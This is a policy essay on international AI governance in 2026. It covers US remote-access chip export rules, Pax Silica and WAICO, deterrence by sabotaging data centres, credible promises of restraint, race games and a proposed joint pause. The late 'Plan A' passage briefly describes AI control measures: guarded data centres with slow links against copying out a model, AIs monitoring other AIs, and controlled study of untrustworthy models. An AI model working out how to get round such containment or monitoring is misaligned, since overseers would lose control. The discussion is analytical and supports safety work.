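Before the November rule, a Chinese company that couldn't import Nvidia's best chips could rent them over the internet from a data centre in, say, Malaysia. BIS (2026) describes the rule's aim as bringing the rules on remote access into line with those on physical shipments. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule applies worldwide, and operators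 can't escape it by splitting the work among linked data centres. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements.

The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the rate of use that MIRI assumes for its treaty, 750 H100s could train another DeepSeek-V3 in under seven weeks. They would need more than four years to reach 10^26 FLOP, and more than 20 years to match the largest runs of 2025. The rule therefore lets Chinese companies rent enough chips to train a respectable model but not a frontier one.

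The US rule restricting remote access to advanced AI chips may not last in its present form. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had previously advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its regulations, and had supported a bill to extend its powers, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). An operator could use that history to challenge the rule in court. The administration is also divided. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, although BIS issued it, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling American chips to China.

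### Pax Silica and the partnership statement

Opponents of binding limits also favor commitments among friendly countries. At a summit in June 2026, ten partners, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands, joined Pax Silica, a non-binding declaration on supply chains. The Dutch signature could be useful because ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, is Dutch. Tanner and colleagues report that, at the same summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, which endorses a pro-growth approach to AI.

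The practical work is still small. The State Department plans a system to speed up shipments of chips and critical minerals by recording where they came from. It will try the system first with Panama's ports and customs. The department has offered between $1 million and $50 million for each of three projects.

Pax Silica does well on the test of partial movement, since a supply chain with 24 cooperating partners is probably more secure than one with 14. Joining also does not prevent a government from regulating AI, as the EU signed and kept its AI Act. But Trump may have made the partnership less attractive. According to WGCU, he said on 20 November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres outside the country, and many partners presumably hoped for that investment.

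### Have the controls slowed Chinese developers?

*US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, in The Straits Times, reports that Chinese laboratories kept closing in on their American rivals after 2022. Four years of chip controls, with large gaps, were not enough to stop Chinese progress. This doesn't prove that the controls failed, because the laboratories might have caught up sooner with free access to chips.

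The evidence since November is more striking, but much of it consists of forecasts. Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) planned to release its flagship GLM-5.5 that month and missed the date. A person familiar with the work told Reuters that the new rule could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later (The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). Moonshot, which rents most of its training power abroad, expects the gap between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access completely. Its next flagship might then arrive around mid-2027.

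The rule took effect only on 19 November, so it can't explain most of a delay to a model due the same month. The same person partly blamed the delay on better defences against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic said in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Z.AI, Moonshot and Alibaba. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the performance of its K3 model.

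Kyle Chan of Brookings says in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that blocking distillation hurts the later stages of training, and so delays updates to existing models fairly soon. He says losing rented chips instead hurts the huge initial runs that produce a new flagship. The companies themselves are blocking distillation, so governments should not credit export controls with all of the slowdown.

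Chinese developers are adapting. Z.AI released GLM-5.4 in late November and says the model's new design lets it match models three or four times its size. Moonshot is looking for computing power in Europe, although the rule applies there too. Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to train on Chinese chips. Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether systems using those chips can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. A delay of six months to a year seems plausible for some companies, but DeepSeek and others with a mixture of chips may lose less time.

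### Do the controls help or hurt an agreement?

Critics worry that export controls destroy the trust an agreement would need. The controls evidently don't prevent all cooperation, since Trump and Xi reached their understanding on military AI when they met in Shenzhen on the day the November rule came into force. But that understanding required no inspections. Under a treaty to cap training, American inspectors would count the chips in Chinese data centres, including those made by Huawei, and would learn how well the export controls were working and where to tighten them. Chinese leaders would be very unlikely to allow that while the controls remained in place. China can also retaliate, as it did against American tariffs in 2025 by restricting exports of rare earths.

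The controls might instead provide leverage to get an agreement. The MIRI draft would use them this way, by denying chips to countries that refuse to join. For the threat to work on China, Chinese developers must want American chips and the United States must be willing to supply them in return for something. Moonshot's dependence on rented chips suggests that they do want them, even though Bessent says China has ordered few H200s. American willingness is more doubtful, since Trump said on 20 November that he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none. China would also have to trust the United States to keep its side of the bargain, and the frequent changes to the controls since 2022 give it little reason to.

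The licensing process offers a modest way to try. Some operators that already serve Chinese companies must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, and BIS will consider each request separately. It could grant licences on condition that the Chinese customer lets independent testers examine the model during training. The data centre would be in a third country, so China would not have to admit American inspectors. Beijing might forbid its companies to accept, but BIS would lose little by making the offer and would learn whether they valued the chips enough to allow testing. The offer will soon be worth much less if Huawei's systems succeed in 2027.

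### Deterrence in place of agreement

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed another way to restrain states. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

A state whose rival is about to build superintelligence may fear that the rival will control it and dominate everyone else, or fail to control it and endanger everyone. In either case the state would rather stop the project, and data centres are easy to damage. It could start by spying, then secretly corrupt the training run, then attack the power supply or cooling, and finally bomb the site. If each state knows that the other can do this, neither has much to gain from racing for sole control. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this already roughly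 describes relations between the great powers. To make this deterrence more stable, they want states to be clear about what would provoke an attack, to build large data centres far from cities, and to be open enough about their projects that rivals don't attack harmless ones.

Deterring AI projects by threatening sabotage appeals to people who distrust treaties, because each state enforces it with its own power. But sabotage usually only delays a project, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens to destroy the attacker's country. Bombing a data centre does not destroy copies of the model stored elsewhere. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Karl Mueller examines how states could avert attacks on AGI projects, including by hardening the facilities, hiding them and making them quicker to recover. Any state that fears sabotage will be tempted to use all of these methods, and each weakens the threat.

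Knowing when to attack is just as hard. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, with no clear sign of when a project becomes dangerous. In the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues that miscalculation is most likely during this long period of uncertainty. Mueller adds that victims may be unable to tell who was behind a covert attack, which makes it hard to threaten retaliation. An engineer may not even know whether a training run failed because of sabotage or a bug, in which case the attack conveys no warning.

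Whether leaders would carry out the threat depends on what they believe about superintelligence. James Fearon argues that even a country with AGI could not safely disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. A leader who agreed with him would have less reason to risk war by bombing a data centre. One who disagreed might feel the "imperative to strike first" that Miles Brundage warns about. Deterrence would therefore depend on both capitals having leaders who are frightened enough to threaten an attack but calm enough to wait for good evidence, which nobody can guarantee.

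The scheme also needs more agreement than its name suggests. States would have to agree roughly on which projects are off limits and let others see enough to verify compliance, which are two of the hardest parts of a treaty. Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people, according to VOA. If he is right, sabotage could at best delay such a system, and governments would still have to decide how to use the extra time.

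## Promises to share access, benefits and power

A country can deter a rival by threatening sabotage only if it can find and damage the rival's data centres. Most countries can't, and most will never train a frontier model, so a lot depends on what the leading countries promise them. Many governments want computers, skills and models now. A smaller group of researchers worries that whoever builds superintelligence first could dominate everyone else, and wants the likely leaders to make promises before that happens.

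### Geneva and Shanghai

The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Governments had put capacity-building first in their submissions, while most other groups had put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). A government with few engineers and patchy internet is unlikely to build a superintelligence and lose control of it, but it can easily fall further behind other countries.

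The two priorities overlap more than the rankings suggest. The co-chairs' summary calls for developing countries to gain the capacity to govern AI as well as use it. An engineer who learns to test models can help a health ministry choose a diagnostic system and warn the ministry when the system is unsafe.

The Dialogue did not commit anyone to providing any of this. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for "locked-in" access for developing countries, as Tanner and colleagues report, and participants asked for more investment in computing power, data and skills. The co-chairs then wrote an 18-page summary. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), their successors should work towards "common understandings" at a second session in New York in May 2027, and the General Assembly has not yet authorised a third.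 The South Centre's *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026) asked for commitments backed by financing and measurable progress. Such a commitment would specify how much computing time is promised, at what price and for how many years.

Later that month, 29 countries, including 10 African and 12 Asian ones, agreed in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. By mid-August it had 38 founding members, none of them in the G7 or the EU.

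Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, reviews the WAICO agreement article by article. WAICO is to match supply with demand among its members, help them build skills, coordinate their rules and technical standards, and encourage open-source AI, all for civilian purposes. But nothing he describes requires members to give each other chips, models or money. Members must pay annual dues, on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, and give a year's notice before leaving. The firmest duty in the agreement is therefore to fund the organisation itself. Poor members must pay too, although the council may take their means into account.

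Each member has one vote in the council, so China can't outvote the others alone. The council tries for consensus and otherwise decides by two-thirds of those present and voting. If all 38 founders ratify, 26 must attend for a valid meeting, and 18 of those could carry a decision. China's influence is more likely to come through money and staff. Sytnik, in *Интеллектуальное большинство*, points out that the headquarters will be in Shanghai and that the agreement doesn't limit how much a single donor may contribute. A donor that pays for most projects will probably also choose most of them.

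WAICO needs only three ratifications to begin. Magliveras warns that with three members, two could hold a valid meeting, making it little more than a bilateral arrangement. China ratified first, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*. Russia's decree accepting the agreement took effect on 26 November. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives the same date for the agreement itself, possibly confusing the two. At WAICO's first summit, in Beijing, an Iranian official was still asking for affordable access to computing power and models (Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*). Iran had signed in August, but that evidently hadn't secured the access it wanted.

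Experts at a forum that Tanner and colleagues summarise said WAICO was more about appearances than clear commitments. They suggested that China has helped other countries more by releasing open models, which anyone can download, than through diplomacy. WAICO would add little unless it made those releases more dependable. The same experts noticed Chinese developers becoming less open under commercial pressure. A promise to keep releasing models would therefore be worth having, but WAICO's members don't have one.

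The United States has offered its partners nothing firmer. Many members of Pax Silica, its supply-chain partnership, want reassurance that they will keep access to American frontier models after the US government delayed one of Anthropic's. In November the United States and nine of those partners signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology from theft and smuggling, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Sytnik reports that Washington has drafted a warning that countries may lose their place in Pax Silica if they join WAICO. Kazakhstan belongs to both, and would have to give up one source of help to keep the other if the United States carried out the threat.

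### How much access is safe?

Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chaired the Geneva meeting, called AI a potential equaliser that could improve health systems and raise productivity, but warned that people could turn it into a weapon (Free Times' *UN AI Summit in Geneva Urges Global Guardrails* (2026)). Wider access to AI increases both the benefits and the risks. Giving a million more farmers good advice about crop disease produces roughly a million times the benefit of advising one, but a single extra person with a working recipe for a deadly virus could cancel all of that benefit.

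Finnveden's list of governance projects for Forethought explains why. If very destructive technology reaches enough people, a small fraction of them will use it. Suppose one person in ten million (an invented figure) would start a deadly epidemic if AI made it easy. If 10,000 people have such an AI, the chance that any of them would do it is about one in 1,000, but if a billion people have it, about 100 would.

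Better defences could solve part of the problem. Finnveden can imagine physical protection against pandemics, but not a cheap defence against a nuclear bomb that goes off nearby. Where defences fail, governments would have to control materials or watch the people who could do the damage, which could be almost everyone. Poor countries would then get both a useful technology and a surveillance system that their rulers could abuse.

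The form of access affects both safety and dependability. When people use a model over the internet, the company that runs it can refuse dangerous requests and close accounts. But the company's government can also cut off a whole country, which Pax Silica's members fear. People can keep using a model they have downloaded, so this form of access is more dependable. It is also more dangerous, because users can remove the model's safeguards and its developer can't recall it if researchers later discover that it helps people make weapons.

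A sensible promise would treat these cases differently. Developers could publish models that tests show to be harmless, which would be good enough for much teaching, translation and routine medicine. For more dangerous models, the leading countries could promise access over the internet, with long notice before they cut anyone off, except users who break the rules. Skills and help with regulation carry little risk and could go to anyone. But tests can't yet reliably show that a model is harmless, which is also a problem for the Conditional AI Safety Treaty.

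Governments can also share what AI produces. A country can use a vaccine or spend a cash payment without having the model that made it possible. This avoids most of the danger of sharing the model, but leaves the country dependent on somebody else's generosity. The UN's scientific panel said the AI divide comes from unequal capacity to influence how AI develops as well as unequal access, and shipments of vaccines would not give countries more of that influence.

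### Promises to make before anyone is far ahead

Unequal influence would matter far more if AI began to improve itself quickly. Finnveden proposed his norm against a "first strike" intelligence explosion because whoever went first would probably leave every other nation powerless. The norm lets a country go first if most other nations agree. They might agree because that country had made convincing preparations to protect them, or because they would otherwise have to wait for somebody less responsible to go first.

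Requiring approval from a majority of nations has odd results, however. The UN has 193 members, so a leading country would need approval from 97 of the other 192, and many of those might be small countries that depend on its aid. If the United States won such a vote, China would be just as frightened. Requiring the consent of every nuclear power would do more to prevent a war, but would give North Korea a veto.

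Another of Finnveden's proposals would instead represent nations in proportion to their populations. Once AI reached a certain level of capability, governments would call a convention of perhaps 1,000 people to decide how to proceed and what should follow. The first round might last a year. On current populations, the United States would have about 40 seats and China about 170, and it's hard to imagine the US Senate agreeing to that.

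His "dubiously enforceable promises" ask for less. The promise to respect other countries' sovereignty would rule out force and also stranger means, such as superhuman persuasion. Nations might also promise others a seat at the negotiations over the future, and a default division of future resources that nobody could change without broad agreement. Finnveden sets three requirements for drafting such promises:

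- They should be meaningful in extreme scenarios.
- They should be plausibly credible in extreme scenarios.
- They should be able to pass while politicians still seriously doubt where AI is leading.

The first and third requirements conflict. Congress would never give a tenth of America's present income to other countries, and a vague pledge to share prosperity would pass easily but mean nothing. A promise that costs nothing unless the economy grows enormously has a better chance of meeting both requirements. Suppose Congress promised other countries 1 per cent of any national income above ten times today's level. American output is about $30 trillion a year, so the promise would cost nothing until output passed $300 trillion. At $600 trillion it would provide $3 trillion a year, or roughly $380 for every person outside the United States, and Americans would keep the other $597 trillion.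 A senator who doubts such growth will happen could vote for the bill expecting it to cost nothing.

That leaves credibility, because a country with $600 trillion a year and the world's only superintelligence could ignore the law or repeal it.

### How a leader could reassure its rivals

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival, or "trample" them, even if AI gave it the power to.

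The United States would have a selfish reason to make such promises. A rival might attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war, if it feared that AI would soon give America a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get its way in everything indefinitely. Patell and Guest doubt that such an advantage is technically possible, since the leader would have to make nuclear retaliation almost harmless. But the rival's fear could start a war even if it were mistaken. Patell and Guest note that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the peace with the Soviet Union, even though this somewhat reduced its ability to win a war.

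They see two obstacles to reassurance. The first is that power shifts, so a penalty that would deter the United States today may seem trivial once AI has made it enormously rich and strong. The second is that intentions change, since a peaceful president may leave office or become less peaceful as domination comes within reach.

Patell and Guest use a simple game to show what a promise would need. The leader knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but the rival doesn't. The leader sends a signal, and the rival decides whether to attack. If the rival doesn't attack, the leader gets its decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it.

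To deter an aggressive leader from breaking its promise, the penalty must be at least as large as what domination is worth to it. If domination is worth 100 and the penalty is 60, the leader will break its promise and come out 40 ahead. If the penalty is 100 or more, it has no reason to do so.

Spending 60 in advance doesn't help the leader prove that it means well. The money is gone whatever the leader does later, so an aggressive leader still gains 100 by attacking. An aggressive leader also has more reason to pay than a restrained one, because avoiding an early war preserves its chance to dominate. The rival therefore learns nothing from the payment. Future costs that the leader bears regardless of its conduct fail for the same reason.

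The chance that a country's intentions will change also limits what its promises can achieve. If war would be a fifth as bad for the rival as being trampled, the rival will hold back only while it puts the chance of being trampled at 20 per cent or less. So even a sincere promise won't prevent an attack if the rival sees a 30 per cent chance that the next president will abandon it.

The paper considers several ways to make restraint believable:

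| Mechanism | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public promise | The leader loses its reputation if it breaks its word | A dominant country may not need a reputation |
| Deposit | A third party holds assets, which the leader forfeits if it attacks | The assets may be worth too little, or the leader may take them back by force |
| Limits built into AI | The systems lack the dangerous abilities, or refuse to use them against other countries | Developers can't yet guarantee this, and rivals can't easily check it |
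| "Active shields" | Weapons fire only after an enemy attacks | They must make up most of the arsenal, and either side may fool their sensors |
| Automatic penalty | A first strike by the leader locks or destroys its own key assets | A false alarm could be disastrous, and the leader could build new systems without the trigger |

Deposits are among the more promising of these signals, because the leader would lose something concrete if it broke its promise. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them over the internet. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them. The United States could leave the chips there indefinitely, because it would still be using them. With a cash deposit, it could wait to be repaid and then attack. However, Trump's opposition to American data centres abroad makes such an arrangement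 less likely.

The steps available now are milder. Developers could write respect for sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how a model should behave. But a company that did this alone could lose government contracts. According to Tanner and colleagues, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 orders the government to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how it uses their products. The measure would therefore need the government's support.

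Congress could also demand a say before any first strike, but it would need to draft the law carefully. Patell and Guest point to a 2014 bill that defined a significant armed conflict as combat by members of the armed forces lasting, or expected to last, more than a week. An attack that AI systems carried out in an afternoon without soldiers might not count. Patell and Guest also suggest closing loopholes that let presidents keep covert action from most of Congress, and appointing officials with a record of restraint. Some of these steps could backfire, since a sudden new rule about AI weapons might convince rivals that the United States was about to acquire them.

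Patell and Guest don't think any one of these near-term measures would be enough, but they think several together might be. They are optimistic because the rival may be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one, and whether it would use it to trample anyone. Suppose the rival puts these chances at 80, 80 and 50 per cent, and will attack if it sees more than a 20 per cent chance of being trampled. Multiplying the three gives 32 per cent, so it attacks. If reassurance cuts the last figure from 50 to 30 per cent, the result falls to about 19 per cent and the rival holds back, even though it still doesn't trust the United States very much.

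The hardest case is a rival that is sure of all three. Partial reassurance would not be enough, and the penalty for breaking the promise would have to exceed the value of ruling the world. The remaining option is to make trampling impossible, for example by building AI that can't or won't help with it. The rival would have to check every powerful American system and confirm that no secret one existed. It would have to worry about ordinary inventions that the AI had helped to produce and that soldiers could use without it. It would also need to know that each generation of AI would pass the limits on to the next. Patell and Guest warn that this last safeguard could be dangerous, because it would deliberately make the AI's goals hard to change, even if they turned out to be wrong. They conclude that credible restraint might still be possible, but only with great political effort and technical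 breakthroughs.

### Can a promise bind an all-powerful country?

The obvious objection to all these promises is that nobody could enforce them against a country that no longer had anything to fear. Patell and Guest's game supports this objection. In it, a leading country that wants to dominate others will accept any penalty they can impose if it stands to gain enough.

But people within a country may disagree about whether to keep its promise. A president who ordered the use of AI to conquer China would need help from officers, engineers and officials, some of whom would take a law against it seriously. As Finnveden observes about coups, AI trained to obey without question would remove this check. The promise therefore needs to cover who may retrain the government's AI systems. If several branches of government had to approve any retraining, and outside auditors could see it, the president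 would have to persuade more people before breaking the promise.

A very rich country would also lose little by keeping some promises. In the example of the 1 per cent payment, the United States would save $3 trillion by breaking its word when it already had $597 trillion. It might also give up very little by respecting other countries' borders, if it could get everything it wanted by trade and invention. Patell and Guest make a similar point when they compare ruling as a tyrant with outgrowing everyone else, though they think this incentive is probably too weak to make a promise credible by itself. The incentive would have no effect on a leader who wanted power for its own sake.

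Timing also limits the objection. A country would become all-powerful only at the end of the process, if ever, but the danger of a preventive war comes earlier, while its rivals can still hurt it. A promise that made them less afraid during those years would serve much of its purpose even if nobody could enforce it afterwards. Patell and Guest add that reassurance might not have to last for ever, because rivals may expect to catch up.

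The objection holds for a ruler who wants to dominate the world and commands AI that always obeys. A promise would not protect anyone from that ruler, and it could help him, because rivals who believed it might not stop him from gaining that power. Other governments should therefore welcome an American or Chinese law that promises restraint, but they would be foolish to give up inspections or limits on training in exchange for it. They should also ask for assets they can hold themselves, such as chips on their own soil, while the leading country still needs their cooperation.

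## Whether restraint would lower the risk

Limits on training are worth insisting on only if they make a disaster less likely. Opponents doubt that they do, for two reasons. Some think each country does best by racing, whatever its rival does, so restraint will never begin or never last. Others think a pause only postpones the danger, and may increase it by letting chips and ideas accumulate.

### A race between two countries

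A simple game shows when the first objection is right. Countries A and B each decide once whether to race for superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3 points (the figures are invented). If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. But if anyone races, there is a chance r of a disaster in which each country loses 10 points, even one that held back. This lowers both countries' average scores by 10r.

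| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets −10r, B gets 5 − 10r |
| **A races** | A gets 5 − 10r, B gets −10r | A gets 2 − 10r, B gets 2 − 10r |

If B races, A is 2 points better off racing too, however large r is, because B has already exposed both countries to the disaster. If B holds back, A gets 5 − 10r by racing and 3 by holding back, so racing is better only when r is below 0.2.

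When r is below 0.2, then, racing is always best. At r = 0.1, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma: both race and get 1 point each, although each would get 3 if both held back. A promise from B doesn't help, because A would race even if it were certain that B would keep its word. Only a penalty for racing could change A's choice.

When r is above 0.2, each country does best to hold back if the other does, and to race if the other races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and assurance can change its outcome. If A thinks B will hold back with probability q, A should hold back too when q is greater than 0.2/r. At r = 0.25, A needs to be 80 per cent sure that B will hold back, but at r = 0.5 it needs to be only 40 per cent sure.

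*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong, uses a similar game. The risk of disaster at which one kind of game switches to the other depends only on how bad disaster is compared with how good winning is, not on how bad it would be to lose to the rival. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the switch comes at a 10 per cent risk, and if it is 99 times as bad, at 1 per cent.

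The same is true of the game above. If holding back alone were worth −5 instead of 0, the threshold would still be 0.2, but at r = 0.5 A would have to be 70 per cent sure that B would hold back too, up from 40. A leader who dreads a rival winning can still favour an agreement, but has good reason to demand much better proof that the rival is complying.

The game simplifies a lot. Both countries know r, whereas real governments disagree about it. If A puts the risk at 10 per cent and B puts it at 40, A will race, and B will race because A does. The game also assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If it added more than 20 percentage points, A would do best to hold back even while B raced. There are no other countries or companies, and neither country can change its decision after seeing what the other does. The most serious simplification is that the danger disappears completely and permanently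 when both hold back, which critics of a pause dispute.

### When a pause serves a country's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a fuller version. Two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. Its two countries, a leader and a laggard, also choose once, between racing and pausing. A country that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of what it builds, a figure based on surveys of researchers. Pausing removes that risk for a country that goes on to win, but makes it less likely to win.

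A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. Losing control costs both countries C. Another quantity, σ, stands for uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. The larger it is, the less a lead or extra speed improves a country's odds. Let Q be the rival's chance of winning when both countries make the same choice, and let B = 0.15/σ. A country prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival if

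C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × Q − 1

and prefers to pause even while its rival races if

C ≥ (0.85W / 0.15) × (e^B − 1) × Q − 1.

For two evenly matched countries, Q is 0.5, and the formulas give these results:

| Conditions | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | C needed to pause if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
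| Smaller advantage, little uncertainty (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, both countries race if C is below 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in a stag hunt, and above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does. When W is 1, the scale puts defeat at 0 and victory at 1, so C measures how much worse disaster is than defeat. C can therefore be below 1.6 even if disaster includes human extinction. A leader who thought living under a rival's domination was as bad as extinction would put C at zero and race.

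A large lead can produce a worse result, which Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. Suppose the leader would win an even contest 88 per cent of the time, C is 2.5, and the other conditions match the first row. The leader is then confident enough to pause, but the laggard races because the pause gives it a chance it would not otherwise have.

They conclude that a moratorium can serve each country's own interest once its leaders think losing control would be bad enough. They also think the perceived harm is growing, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments founded from 2023 onwards. This is good evidence of what researchers and voters think, but the calculation depends on what leaders believe. Trump's speech to the UN in September suggested that he thinks W is close to 1 and C is fairly low.

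The result also depends heavily on the assumption that a pause makes superintelligence perfectly safe. When both countries pause in this model, one of them still eventually wins, and nothing goes wrong. If pausing slowed a country just as much but only cut the winner's risk from 15 per cent to 10, the C needed for a joint pause in the first row would rise from 1.6 to about 6.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, mainly because it makes the opposite assumption, that a country does not reduce the chance of catastrophe by waiting. How bad the catastrophe would be therefore has no effect on the country's decision to race. The same is true in the simple game when B races, since A loses 10r either way.

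Companies may face a similar trap. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2026) finds that once a market is large enough, firms race to build artificial general intelligence even though they expect achieving it to leave them worse off. Ways for firms to commit themselves help in some of the conditions the paper models. A government that restrained all its developers at once might therefore benefit them.

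### How people behave in a race

People may not calculate as these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played an online race in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In each round, players chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Races lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and whoever was ahead at the end won a prize.

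The more often winners had chosen unsafe development, the more likely they were to lose everything they had earned. The maximum chance was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, although the experimenters had predicted they would be. A separate test of players' appetite for risk also failed to predict who would choose unsafe development.

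Their rivals' choices mattered more. When a player had just made a safe choice and was level with the rival, the odds of switching to unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the fullest analysis, being ahead made players safer if both had just played safe, but the effect was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first choices (p = 0.113). The effect also seems to disappear among players who had just made an unsafe choice. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment should test them before anyone relies on them.

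Each player's recklessness also endangered only their own money, so the experiment can't show whether the risk of a shared disaster would make people hold back. It does give some support to the argument for assurance drawn from the stag hunt, because players tended to copy a rival's unsafe choices. A government that can see its rival being careful may find it easier to be careful itself.

### What forecasters expect

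Forecasters have estimated how much the speed of progress matters. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's ninth survey, held between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Respondents answered questions about a catastrophe in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years.

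The panel described two scenarios for 2030. In the slow one, AI is merely a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave these chances of a catastrophe:

| By the year | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The experts were asked how dangerous the future would be if AI progress turned out to be slow, not about a treaty to slow it, so we can't conclude from their answers that a treaty would cut the risk this century by eight percentage points. The reason for slow progress affects the risk. If today's methods stopped working, nobody would know how to build a dangerous system. Under a treaty, people might know how to build one but have promised not to, and some might try in secret.

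The scenarios also describe the world only up to 2030. If a treaty held AI back until 2035 and then collapsed, the rapid scenario might still happen a few years late, with much of its risk. But a treaty could do more good than slow progress alone, since it might bring inspections and more safety research. Eight points could therefore be too high or too low.

The forecasters' reasoning does give restraint some support. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a very large one. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050, so governments will probably get some warning.

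Even cutting the risk by a full eight percentage points might not justify a long halt. On the most optimistic view of superintelligence, a ten-year halt has to cut the risk of extinction by 7.5 points to break even. The survey also counted catastrophes that would kill little more than a tenth of humanity, so the cut in extinction risk alone could be smaller than eight points.

### What the time would be for

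A pause is more likely to reduce the risk if people use it well. The most detailed plan for using one well is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project, an American non-profit, published in its July 2026 scenario *AI 2040*. The scenario's six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In the scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

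Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, explains that the two countries jointly raise a limit on AI capability beyond today's models, until AI is about as able as the most brilliant people. They pause there in the mid-2030s and use huge numbers of these systems to work on alignment.

The plan does not depend on the systems being trustworthy. They work in guarded data centres whose connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries monitor them, and people examine anything suspicious. Researchers also create untrustworthy models under tight controls to study how they behave. The plan's supporters accept that these measures would not contain a superintelligence, so they would stop before building one.

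Somebody would still have to check the systems' work. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that people's capacity to verify what AI produces grows much more slowly than AI's capacity to produce it. A pause could give experts and their tools time to catch up. But they also point out that people become experts by doing junior work, which AI is taking over. If companies kept replacing junior staff with existing models during a pause, fewer people could be able to check an alignment proposal at the end of it than at the start.

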